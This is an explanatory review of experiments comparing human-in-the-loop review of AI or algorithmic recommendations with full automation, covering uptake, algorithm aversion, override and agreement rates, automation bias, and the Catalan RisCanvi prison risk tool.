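# Human review of AI recommendations compared with letting the AI decide alone

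## The two designs and what experiments compare

Banks, courts and hospitals use AI systems to recommend decisions. They can let a system's output take effect as it stands, or show it to a person who may change it first. Lawmakers in the European Union have called for human oversight of some of these systems. Experiments can measure how much reviewers change the output and whether their changes improve it.

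Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested both designs with a large German savings bank. In 2021 the bank was considering a new investment for its customers, who would fund personal loans and earn interest if the borrowers repaid. The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from an online lending platform. The network estimates the chance of default from seven facts about a loan, including the amount, the interest rate, and the borrower's income and occupation. Fixed rules turn that estimate into one of seven risk classes and a recommendation to invest or not.

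Without review, the customer gets the network's risk class and recommendation. With review, a banker reads the same seven facts, makes a first judgement, sees the network's risk class and then decides on a final risk class and recommendation, which the customer gets instead. Twenty-seven bankers did this for ten loans each, and their final recommendations matched the network's in 70% of cases. The researchers then showed customers ten loans. The reviewed advice for each loan was the advice bankers had given most often. Reviewed and unreviewed advice differed on the risk class of six loans and on the recommendation for two, but each was right about seven of the ten loans.

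### Who can change the output

In a human-in-the-loop design, a person (the reviewer) sees the algorithm's recommendation and can change it (an override) before it takes effect. In a non-participatory design, the algorithm's output takes effect before anyone can change it. Most researchers call this "full automation" or "full delegation".

The two designs differ in whether a person can change the output, even if nobody does. In Sele and Chugunova's (2024) experiment, *Putting a human in the loop*, 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, used short profiles to forecast how American high-school pupils had ranked in a maths test. Before each block of five profiles, they chose whether to take estimates from a statistical model or from another person. For one group, the estimate was automatically recorded as the participant's forecast. The other group saw the estimate already filled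 in and could submit it or replace it with any other number. That group left 37% of the estimates unchanged, but those cases still belong to the human-in-the-loop design because the participant could have changed them. The experimenters labelled the unreviewed arrangement "Delegation" and, in a summary for lawyers on Oxford Law Blogs, also titled *Putting a Human in the Loop*, called it "fully automated decision-making".

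A design is non-participatory if nobody can alter a particular output before it takes effect, even if people are involved in other ways. An engineer may set the algorithm's threshold, an auditor may read a sample of its decisions a month later, and a clerk may explain them over the telephone, without any of them being a reviewer. Supervisors are harder to classify. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, distinguish an AI that advises a human decision-maker from an AI that decides while a human watches for anomalies and steps in. A supervisor who can stop a decision in time has the same power as a reviewer, but may in practice look closely at very few cases.

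Green and Chen (2020), two computer scientists at Harvard, objected in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* that the term "human-in-the-loop" puts the algorithm at the centre and treats people as a means of improving it. In a courtroom the judge decides and the algorithm is an aid, so they prefer "algorithm-in-the-loop" and ask evaluators to examine the human's decisions ahead of the algorithm's. Both terms can fit the same arrangement, but they imply different things to measure. In one of their experiments, online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested before it, and some of the workers saw a computer-generated risk score. When the score pointed to a higher risk than people would otherwise have predicted, it influenced predictions about Black defendants 25.9% more strongly than predictions about white defendants. An audit of the score alone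 could not have revealed this difference.

### The chooser, the reviewer and the recipient

The bank case separates three roles that many studies merge. The bank chooses whether to use the network, the bankers review its output, and the customers are the recipients, meaning the people who receive the advice or are bound by the decision. If a judge reads a risk score and then detains a defendant, the defendant is also a recipient, even though he is not given a choice about accepting the advice.

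When one party chooses the tool and another reviews its output, the two may disagree. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) gives the examples of Kentucky and Virginia, where courts adopted risk scores partly to jail fewer people before trial, but judges often overrode scores that favoured release. We can therefore learn little about what happened to defendants from the fact that both states adopted the algorithm.

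In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the same person chose the source of the estimate, reviewed the estimate and collected a bonus for accuracy. The pupils in the profiles came from a study begun in 2009 and had nothing at stake. An experiment of this kind can show how the right to adjust affects the person who holds it, but not how recipients respond, because a recipient gains no control when a banker or a judge gets the final say. A bank customer might find the banker's involvement reassuring, suspect a sales tactic, or think that people only add errors to a good calculation. Yang and colleagues set out these possibilities and wrote that they knew of no earlier research on how human involvement in an AI-based service affects its users. To find out, they ran a separate experiment in the bank's branches, assigning each customer at random to a source of advice.

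### Human alone, AI alone, human with AI

A full comparison of accuracy has three arms: people deciding alone, the algorithm deciding alone, and people deciding after seeing the algorithm's recommendation. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a statistical synthesis of 106 experiments, included only experiments that reported all three. As an example, it cites work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. The last two columns below are differences between the accuracies.

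| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Gain over human alone | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |

Without the AI-alone arm, the hotel task would look like the greater success, because the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points there and by only 9 on the bird task. These gains show how much better people do with an algorithm than without one. Someone deciding whether to add a human reviewer to an algorithm needs the comparison with the AI alone, in the last column. On the hotel task, the AI alone was right more often than people using its advice, so adding reviewers reduced accuracy.

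Researchers call it augmentation when a human and an AI together do better than the human alone, and synergy when they do better than either the human or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation on average, but not synergy. In more than 95% of the systems they collected, the human made the final decision, so the evidence is mostly about reviewers with full power to override the AI.

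Green and Chen put the three arms into one formula in their 2019 experiments:

gain = (score of people with the algorithm − score of people without it) / (score of the algorithm − score of people without it)

A gain of 0 means that the algorithm did not help people at all, and a gain of 1 means that people with the algorithm did exactly as well as the algorithm alone. The reviewer adds something only if the gain is above 1. In the hotel task, the gain is (69 − 55) / (73 − 55), or about 0.78, so people captured roughly four fifths of the improvement that the algorithm alone would have delivered. The formula makes sense only where the algorithm beats unaided people, which it does not do in the bird task. In Green and Chen's own tasks, online workers estimated the risk that a defendant would violate the terms of release or that a borrower would default. Four of the five ways of presenting the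 risk score made predictions reliably better than those of people who never saw it. A study that compared only people with and without the score would have found just this improvement. But on a scale where 1 is perfect, participants in the pretrial task averaged 0.768 across all conditions, while the risk score alone reached 0.803.

An AI-alone arm usually needs no extra participants, since researchers can run the model over the same cases. They do need to know the right answer, and in lending and bail they know it only for loans that a lender granted and defendants whom a court released. Green and Chen used only such cases, so their results do not cover the people whom the lender or the court turned down. An arm calculated this way also cannot show how people behave. To learn whether people are willing to hand over a decision, an experimenter must take the final say away from some of them,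 as Sele and Chugunova did. Few field trials have included all three arms so far, though Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a plan for one in which a bank gives an AI assistant to randomly chosen loan officers and compares them with officers working alone and with the assistant alone.

### Measures of use, influence and accuracy

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers defined the effectiveness of human-AI work inconsistently across kinds of tasks. Much of the apparent conflict in this field arises because studies report results on different measures. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, for example, giving people the right to adjust the algorithm's forecasts made them more willing to choose the algorithm but made the resulting forecasts slightly worse.

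Uptake is how often people choose the algorithm over an alternative, so it depends on what the alternative is. Sele and Chugunova offered another person's estimates. Other experimenters offer participants their own unaided judgement, which people tend to overrate, making them less likely to choose the algorithm. When uptake is voluntary, participants also select themselves into the groups of users and non-users. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment in which groups of three traded chips, some participants could let an AI delegate send offers without anyone modifying them, and others could ask an AI advisor for suggestions and change them. Participants who declined the delegate earned slightly more than people in groups with no AI, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.054), while those who declined the advisor showed no such advantage. Perhaps the better negotiators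 declined the delegate, or perhaps they profited from partners who used it. Either way, comparing users with non-users would not isolate the effect of the tool.

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation, and the override rate is the share in which the reviewer departs from it. For yes-or-no decisions, the two add up to 100%. For numerical estimates, an override can be small or large, so researchers also report its size. Sele and Chugunova's participants changed 63% of the estimates, and the average change was 6.9 percentile ranks, counting unchanged estimates as zero.

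People can often agree with an algorithm without having been persuaded by it. Spillner and colleagues asked 298 people to judge whether university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Participants' final answers agreed with the AI 73% of the time. Half the participants answered once before seeing the AI's answer. Much of their agreement came from cases where they had already chosen the same answer as the AI, and when the answers differed, they switched only 35% of the time.

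For judgements on a numerical scale, weight on advice measures the change of mind directly:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a loan officer puts the risk of default at 20%, the model puts it at 60%, and the officer settles on 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way to the model's figure. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, 0.5 means she split the difference, and 1 means she adopted its figure. The measure is unreliable when the first judgement is close to the advice. An officer who starts at 58%, sees 60% and ends at 55% has moved only three points but gets a weight of −1.5, and if she starts at exactly 60%, the formula divides by zero. Green and Chen, who used a closely related measure, dropped every case where the two differed by less than five percentage points. Yang and colleagues avoided the measure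 because their customers made yes-or-no choices, and because it excludes anyone whose first choice the advice confirmed, even though the confirmation may have influenced that person too.

To calculate weight on advice, researchers also need each participant's answer before they see the advice, and asking for it changes the procedure under study. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, giving participants the AI's support either before or after they judged a defendant. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who had to answer first accepted more of the AI's wrong recommendations than people who saw the recommendation immediately. In Green and Chen's experiment, however, participants who answered first made the most accurate predictions. In their other conditions, Green and Chen avoided asking for a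 first answer by using the average prediction of people who never saw the algorithm as the starting point.

These measures of influence don't show whether the influence was good, because a reviewer who gives full weight to a wrong recommendation scores the same as one who gives full weight to a right one. Experiments need to measure accuracy separately, as the share of correct decisions or, for forecasts, the average distance from the true value.

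### Stated trust and actual reliance

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, but the answers may predict their behavior poorly. Spillner and colleagues gave participants a trust questionnaire after the last case and compared the answers with how often each person had agreed with the AI. The correlation was 0.25, so stated trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. The correlation with switching was no higher.

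Reported trust and reliance can differ for ordinary reasons. Someone may follow a system she trusts only moderately because she trusts herself less, or decide alone despite trusting it a good deal because the stakes feel high. Someone else may rate a system highly just because it keeps agreeing with him. The experiment used an imaginary university job and paid everyone the same regardless of accuracy, so the correlation might differ where mistakes have consequences. Still, a survey in which people say they trust a reviewed system more is weak evidence that they will follow it more. Participants who thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI than the others, but relied on it just as much.

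## Uptake: whether the right to adjust makes people use an algorithm more

An organisation gains nothing from an accurate algorithm that its staff or customers decline to use. One argument for the human-in-the-loop design is that people may be more willing to use an algorithm if they keep the final say. This argument grew out of laboratory findings that people abandon good algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

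### Algorithm aversion after visible mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a university laboratory to play an admissions officer at a business school. Participants used eight facts about real students, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, to forecast how each had ranked in their class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten students. The choice applied to all ten, so anyone who chose the model let it decide every forecast.

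Before choosing, one group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the results, another watched the model make 15, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The model forecast more accurately than people did, whose average errors in the business-school task were 15–29% larger. Yet participants who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 participants, had the same result when the task was to rank American states by their number of airline passengers. Human errors in that task were almost twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, but as a group they were among the least likely to choose it.

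Confidence ratings help to explain this. In the first study, people rated their confidence in the model's forecasts at a little over 3 out of 5 if they had not seen its results, and at about 2.5 if they had. Seeing the human forecaster's mistakes lowered confidence in that forecaster in only one of the four studies that tested for it, even though those mistakes were larger than the model's. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid participants for getting within 20 percentiles of the right answer, an easier target than the usual five, participants became more confident in themselves and chose the model less often.

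In this work, most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it over their own judgement, and aversion appeared once participants had seen it make mistakes. Other researchers have often cited the work as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, which is a broader claim than it supports.

### A small right to adjust

People who reject a model because they expect it to make mistakes might accept it if they can correct those mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) with 288 people, who forecast the maths-test ranks of 20 American high-school pupils from nine facts about each. Everyone learned that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, and 32% chose the model. In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust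 each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely, and 73% chose it.

The next experiment, with 816 online workers, tested smaller allowances. The model was chosen by 47% of participants who could not adjust its forecasts, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. The differences between the last three figures could easily be due to chance. Participants who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5.0 on average, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3.

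People have an ordinary economic reason to prefer an adjustable model, since they can leave its forecasts alone unless they think they know better. That could explain much of the jump from 32% to 76%. It explains the two-percentile result poorly, because an adjustment of two percentiles can't much improve a forecast that typically misses by 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome and care little about how much. They did not test limits below 2 percentiles or between 10 percentiles and no limit, so the preference may be weaker or stronger at those limits.

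Higher uptake also did not always bring final forecasts closer to the model's. In the online experiment, the group with the 10-percentile allowance chose the model far more often than the group with no allowance, but its forecasts overall were not reliably closer to the model's (p = 0.475). They were still more accurate. The groups with smaller allowances made forecasts that were both closer to the model's and more accurate.

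A third experiment examined people's choices after they had used the model and seen the results. The researchers required some of 818 online workers to use the model unaltered for a first round of ten forecasts and let others adjust its forecasts, either freely or by up to 10 percentiles. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the procedure, and those with the limit were about as satisfied as those without it. All participants then learned how far off their first-round forecasts had been and chose a method for a second round. More than 80% of each group kept using the model in some form. The unaltered model was chosen by 30% of those who had been able to adjust forecasts in the first round, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it unaltered.

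So having the final say for a while may make people more willing to give it up. Dietvorst and colleagues mention another possible explanation. The people who had to use the unaltered model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never found out how bad their forecasts would have been.

### When the alternative is another person

In most of these experiments, the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own judgement, which people tend to overrate. They also discount advice from other people, typically moving only about a third of the way towards it. A participant who rejects an algorithm may therefore be overconfident rather than particularly distrustful of machines.

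*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared how people use advice from an algorithm and advice from other people. In the first experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the truth, but some participants read that an algorithm had calculated it and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The average weight on advice, meaning how far participants moved from their first guess toward the advice as a fraction of the gap, was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. Participants also relied more on the algorithm when forecasting which songs would climb the charts and how attractive one person would find another. Other researchers in the field, given a description of one of the experiments, predicted the opposite result.

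The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate, and among national-security professionals who made forecasts regularly. These professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy. The rest of the evidence on uptake comes mostly from students and online workers, so it may not apply to professionals.

Participants in the weight-guessing experiment always had the final say, so the experiment can show how much an algorithm's advice influences people, but not whether they would use the algorithm if they couldn't overrule it. Sele and Chugunova studied the two questions together. They kept another person as the alternative to the algorithm and varied whether participants could adjust what they received.

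### Sele and Chugunova's experiment

The task was the one with 20 high-school pupils and nine facts about each. Each of the 292 participants chose a source four times, once per block of five profiles. The researchers randomly assigned 108 of them to the Delegation condition, without the right to adjust, and 184 to the human-in-the-loop condition. At the end, the software picked one of the 20 forecasts, and the participant earned 15 Swiss francs if it was within five percentiles of the pupil's true rank, with three francs less for each further five percentiles of error.

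The researchers designed the study so that neither source would seem more accurate. They told participants that the statistical model and the other person both missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and described the two in similar words. They also selected the estimates so that the model's and the person's differed by at most two percentiles for any one pupil.

Even without the right to adjust, people in the Delegation condition chose the algorithm in 66% of cases, well above the 50% that indifference would produce. The right to adjust raised the share by 7 percentage points, to about 73% (p = 0.01), and most of the increase came from people who chose the algorithm every time. Participants who could adjust were also more confident in the forecasts they submitted, at 48 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 41 under Delegation.

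Forecasts were slightly worse in the human-in-the-loop condition, though, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 under Delegation (p = 0.04), an increase of about 3%. Participants altered the algorithm's estimates as often as the human ones but by somewhat less, which Sele and Chugunova interpret as a sign of automation bias.

Participants also adjusted the estimates that most needed correction less often, and by less, than the others. The researchers defined a large error as an estimate at least 26 percentiles from the truth, which covered the worst quarter. Participants adjusted 60% of these estimates and 64% of the rest (p = 0.02). When they did adjust, they moved the estimates with large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the rest by 11.3.

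Participants nevertheless favored human oversight of algorithms. When asked how often a human should remain involved when an algorithm makes important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average, and more than 30% answered 100. They had not been told how their own adjustments had turned out.

### What the seven points measure

The rise in uptake is much smaller here than in the experiments that introduced the right to adjust.

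| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Chose the algorithm without the right to adjust | Chose the algorithm with the right to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | Own forecasts | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | Own forecasts | 47% | 68–71% |
| Sele and Chugunova | Another person's estimates | 66% | about 73% |

Most of the difference probably comes from what people could choose instead of the algorithm. The task was the same in all three rows, and all the participants knew roughly how far off the model was. But in the first two rows, people who turned down the algorithm used their own forecasts, so only those who chose the algorithm gave up control. The right to adjust its forecasts gave them some control back. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants with the right to adjust could change either the human estimate or the algorithm's,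 so both options gave them the same control.

In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people an algorithm's forecasts and others the forecasts of an earlier participant, with or without the right to adjust them by up to five percentiles. Being allowed to adjust the forecasts raised use of the algorithm from 46% to 69% and use of the earlier participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. The two increases did not differ significantly. If the right to adjust makes an algorithm and a person more attractive by the same amount, giving people that right over both should hardly change which one they choose.

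Sele and Chugunova measured whether control makes people more likely to choose the algorithm over another adviser, so an employer can't use the seven-point figure to estimate how many more staff would use an algorithm if they could overrule it. Staff usually have their own judgement to fall back on, and for them the increases of 21 to 44 points in the first two rows are the better guide.

The seven-point difference may also be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.01 is about what you get if you treat all 1,168 choices as independent, 432 under Delegation and 736 in the other condition. But 292 people made those choices, four each, and someone who picks the algorithm once is likely to pick it again. If everyone had made the same choice all four times, there would be only 292 independent observations, and the same difference would have a p-value of about 0.2. The correct p-value is somewhere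 between 0.01 and 0.2. A correlation of only about 0.2 between one person's choices would raise it above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

Sele and Chugunova ran two further checks. A regression controlling for demographic characteristics and the block of profiles confirmed the difference, and a test on the whole distribution of choices gave p < 0.001. Both checks are less reassuring if they did not allow for repeated choices by the same person, and the article describes such a correction only for regressions on how far participants changed the estimates.

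The human-in-the-loop condition also used a lottery that gave participants their chosen source only 60% of the time, while Delegation had no lottery. The researchers used it to test whether people are better at reviewing a source they have chosen, and found that they were not. Participants knew the odds from the start. People may choose differently when they know they might not get their choice, so the lottery could account for some of the seven points, or it could have hidden a larger effect.

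Finally, participants received no feedback on individual predictions. They read that the model missed by 15 to 20 percentiles, but never saw an actual error, such as a pupil predicted at the 70th percentile who had ranked at the 35th. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiments, seeing such errors drove people away from the model. Sele and Chugunova left feedback out deliberately because in many real applications the outcome comes late or never. A university, for example, may wait years to learn whether an applicant did well. Where people see outcomes often, as in forecasting next week's sales, a 66% preference for the algorithm may not last.

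### Uptake against accuracy

Dietvorst and colleagues found that the right to adjust made forecasts more accurate, and Sele and Chugunova found that it made them less accurate. The two results are compatible. A right to adjust has two effects on accuracy: more people use the algorithm, and those who use it can spoil its output. Suppose that the algorithm's average error is m, the error of people who adjust it is a, and the error of people who go without it is h. If a share p₀ of people use the algorithm when they cannot adjust it, and a share p₁ when they can, the right to adjust lowers the average error when

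p₁ × (h − a) > p₀ × (h − m)

In the second round of the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on themselves, 18.2 for people who used the unaltered model, and 17.9 for people who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles. If uptake matched the online experiment, at 47% for the unaltered model and 71% for the adjustable one, offering the unaltered model would cut the average error by 0.47 × 6.3, or 3.0 percentiles, compared with everyone relying on themselves. Offering the adjustable model would cut it by 0.71 × 6.6, or 4.7. On these numbers, a limited right to adjust reduces the average error by a further 1.7 percentiles, nearly all of it because more people use the model.

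People who could change the model's forecasts without limit, however, missed by 20.25 percentiles. If 71% of people used the model on those terms, the left side would also be 3.0, and the benefit would disappear. These figures are rough because participants chose their own methods, and the uptake and the errors come from different samples. Still, they give an organisation that wants the extra uptake a reason to consider limiting how far reviewers can move the output. In the experiments, the limit only slightly reduced satisfaction and willingness to use the model.

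In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the alternative was exactly as accurate as the algorithm. That makes h equal to m, so the right side is zero, and attracting more people to the algorithm cannot offset any harm done by adjusting. The researchers acknowledge that they made the two equally accurate to isolate people's preferences, and that in practice an algorithm is often more accurate than the person it would replace. Their experiment shows that adjusting can reduce accuracy, but not whether a human-in-the-loop design loses more accuracy this way than it gains by bringing in people who would otherwise have refused the algorithm.

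### Errors that reviewers could not have seen

Sele and Chugunova found that participants intervened less often when the estimate was badly wrong, and concluded that they failed as an "emergency brake" against bad decisions. But the participants saw only the same nine facts as the model, so they probably could not have known which estimates were wrong.

Suppose two pupils have identical profiles and the model puts both at the 60th percentile. One ranked at the 62nd and the other at the 25th, perhaps because she was ill on the day of the test. The second estimate is far off, but even a perfect reviewer who saw only the profiles would treat both pupils the same way. A teacher who knew about the illness could have corrected the estimate.

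Participants could still have improved on the model if it had used the nine facts badly, for example by ignoring a warning sign that people recognise. There is no sign of this in the results. If a good model has already used everything the reviewer can see, we should expect the reviewer to adjust large and small errors about equally often, and 60% and 64% are fairly close.

The remaining four points may be due to the particular pupils in the study. Every participant saw the same 20 profiles, and the two sources gave nearly the same estimate for each, so the large errors belonged to about five pupils. If participants adjusted the estimate for one of those five 44% of the time and the estimates for the other four 64% of the time, the average would be 60%. Sele and Chugunova found that people were less inclined to adjust very high or very low estimates, which could produce such a pattern. Settling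 the question would require profiles of more pupils, not just more participants.

The accuracy result has the same limit, because all participants under Delegation submitted almost the same 20 estimates. The figure of 17.4 therefore measures how well one set of estimates happened to fit 20 pupils. With 20 other pupils, the loss of accuracy from adjusting might have been larger or smaller.

Outside the laboratory, a reviewer may know things the algorithm does not. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that large adjustments can then improve forecasts, and that tightly limiting them could do harm. Sele and Chugunova see the opposite risk, that the reviewer would know less than a modern system because the system may draw on far more information than a person can take in.

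### What control is worth to people

To study how much people would give up to have control, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked participants to choose between an algorithm and a human expert, and varied what each offered. In the first of three experiments, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. The algorithm and the expert each promised a return of either 3% or 21%, and each either left the final decision to the participant, who could refuse the transfer, or moved the money automatically. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

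The algorithm's return affected participants' preferences far more than control did. Raising the return from 3% to 21% moved the average preference from 2.6 to 5.0, while letting participants decide for themselves whether to follow the algorithm moved it only from 3.5 to 4.0. Participants showed no reliable preference for either the human or the machine as such.

The second experiment repeated the choice with 210 people and a real pound each. Those who picked an option with control could press one button to buy or another to abort. Control had no detectable effect. This is weak evidence that people don't care about control, because the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect medium effects and the effect in the first experiment was small. The right to abort was also worth very little, since using it meant keeping the pound and giving up an expected profit.

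In the third experiment, 210 people imagined that an algorithm or a human expert would pick a partner for a date, with a promised accuracy of 75% or 95%. This time, control had a larger effect than accuracy. Giving participants the final say over the algorithm's match raised the average preference from 2.7 to 4.4, while raising the algorithm's accuracy increased it from 2.9 to 4.2. Overall, participants slightly preferred the human expert. Schaap and colleagues suggest that the criteria for a good match are less clear than those for a good investment, and that a bad match can feel like a threat to one's identity.

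The comparison between control and benefits depends on the numbers the researchers chose. A 21% return is seven times a 3% return, a difference large enough to make most other factors look unimportant. If the returns had been 9% and 11%, control might well have mattered more than benefits in the investment experiment too. The effect of control is easier to compare across the two imagined situations, because the researchers described and measured it in much the same way in both. It was more than three times as large for dating as for investing, so organisations have reason to be cautious about applying a result from one kind of decision to another.

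Participants in these experiments could veto the algorithm's choice but not edit it, whereas participants in the forecasting experiments could make edits. They were also deciding about their own money and how to spend their own evening, so they had the final say over results they would live with themselves. How recipients react when someone else has the final say is a separate question.

The dating experiment also included Sele and Chugunova's comparison between control over both options and control over neither. When only the algorithm offered control, the average preference was 5.6, clearly favouring the algorithm. When only the human expert did, it was 2.2. The average was 3.10 when both offered control and 3.11 when neither did. Preferences shifted strongly towards whichever option alone offered control, but offering it for both did not increase preference for the algorithm. If forecasting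 works the same way, a general wish for control does not explain Sele and Chugunova's seven-point difference, which may instead be due to the lottery over sources or chance.

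## Deference: how reviewers treat a recommendation

People using an algorithm they can overrule can make two kinds of mistakes. They can accept a bad recommendation, which researchers call overreliance, or reject a good one, called underreliance. Automation bias is a form of overreliance in which people follow an automated recommendation despite having evidence against it.

An agreement rate reveals neither mistake. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them right, and two reviewers each accept 80.

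| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Reviewer B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

Reviewer A corrects every error, while Reviewer B does worse than the algorithm would have done alone. Both have an agreement rate of 80%.

Aviation was among the first fields where researchers documented automation bias, and Agudo and colleagues cite later work in health care, the military and process control. Over more than two decades, these researchers described people using an automated aid as a shortcut instead of looking for other information. Agudo and colleagues found the experimental evidence in criminal justice weaker and less consistent, although one figure from Spanish prisons seemed to suggest extreme deference.

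### What RisCanvi's 96.8% agreement rate means

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. El Periódico (2021) reports that staff interview prisoners every six months, and an algorithm uses the answers to rate their risk of reoffending as high, medium or low. Officials treat the rating as a recommendation when they decide on parole, temporary leave and transfers. Telos, a magazine of the Fundación Telefónica, cites a report in *La Vanguardia* that professionals contradicted the algorithm in only 3.2% of 89,638 uses.

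Alongside this figure, Agudo and colleagues report that only 18% of the prisoners rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Together, the two figures suggest that staff were approving a great many wrong predictions, though neither proves it.

Some of the agreement must come from cases in which staff would have given the same rating without the tool. If m is the share of such cases, and s is the share of the remaining cases in which staff give way to the tool, then

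agreement = m + (1 − m) × s

Staff agreed with the tool 96.8% of the time, but the records don't show how often they deferred to it, because staff confirm or modify the tool's rating without first writing down their own. If they would have matched the tool 70% of the time anyway, they deferred in 89% of the cases where they would have disagreed. If they would have matched it 90% of the time, they deferred in 68% of those cases, and if they would have matched it 96.8% of the time, they never deferred.

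Staff also influence the rating before they review it. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's developers, explains in a chapter of Cervelló Donderis's (2025) *I Jornadas de Investigación en Criminología* that the tool uses 43 risk factors and four moderating factors, and depends on professionals to code the information. A psychologist who considers a prisoner dangerous may express that view in the coding and then have no reason to change the result. Other staff may disagree with a rating but let it stand because a second person has to approve any change, which would be a failure of review but not automation bias.

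The 18% figure doesn't cover prisoners with low or medium ratings, who are the large majority. It also doesn't show that the high ratings were mistaken, because a high-risk group can have a reoffending rate well below 50% and still be much riskier than everyone else. Andrés Pueyo reports a 2020 study in which 21.7% of the people who later returned to prison had a high rating, 94.1% of those who did not return had a lower rating, and the overall accuracy was 81.9%. These numbers imply that about 43% of those with a high rating returned to prison, compared with about 17% of everyone in the study. The gap between 43% and 18% may come from different definitions of reoffending or different groups of prisoners.

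The same numbers imply that people who returned to prison without a high rating outnumbered false alarms by more than two to one. If staff defer too much, their more common mistake may be accepting a falsely reassuring rating. The figures describe the older algorithm, which the Catalan government planned to update in 2025, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025).

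Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias and a culture of caution have led Spanish professionals to set aside their own judgement when using RisCanvi and VioGén, a police tool that assesses the danger to victims of domestic violence. He relies on regulations, technical evaluations and institutional documents, which can show the pressures on staff but not what they would have decided without the tool. Even an override may not remove the tool's influence. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) mentions reports of cases in which staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and justified the change, but prosecutors cited the original score to oppose release.

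### Anchoring on the algorithm's answer

Agudo and colleagues suspected that tools like RisCanvi encourage deference because the official sees the rating before clicking to confirm or modify it. The rating could act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. The researchers therefore compared this order with one in which people judge the case before they see the system's answer.

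In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, about a homicide, threats and a trespass. Each case came with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third, and participants did not know its error rate.

The AI-first group saw this rating and either confirmed it or changed it to high, medium or low. After the rating disappeared from the screen, they gave their final judgement on the same scale. The judge-first group gave their judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. The table shows the results for the third case.

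| Group | Own judgement correct | Kept the AI's wrong rating | Changed it to "medium" | Changed it to the correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first (76 people) | 37% | 20% | 46% | 34% |
| Judge first (74 people) | 66% | 14% | 43% | 43% |

People who had seen the AI's wrong rating were far less likely to judge the case correctly than people who had not yet seen it (p < 0.001). Still, 125 of the 150 participants overrode the AI. More than half of those 125 moved only as far as "medium", although the statements pointed clearly one way. An override rate would count all 125 as having resisted the error, but only 58 of them corrected it.

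Judging first did not reliably protect people either. Among those who judged first, 66% had the right answer before they saw the AI's rating, but only 43% did afterwards. This was still nine points better than the AI-first group at the same step, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256). The experiment had so few people that it can't rule out a benefit of 20 points or more.

Seeing the AI's rating first also had an advantage. In the two cases that the AI got right, 63% of the people who saw its rating first judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged without it.

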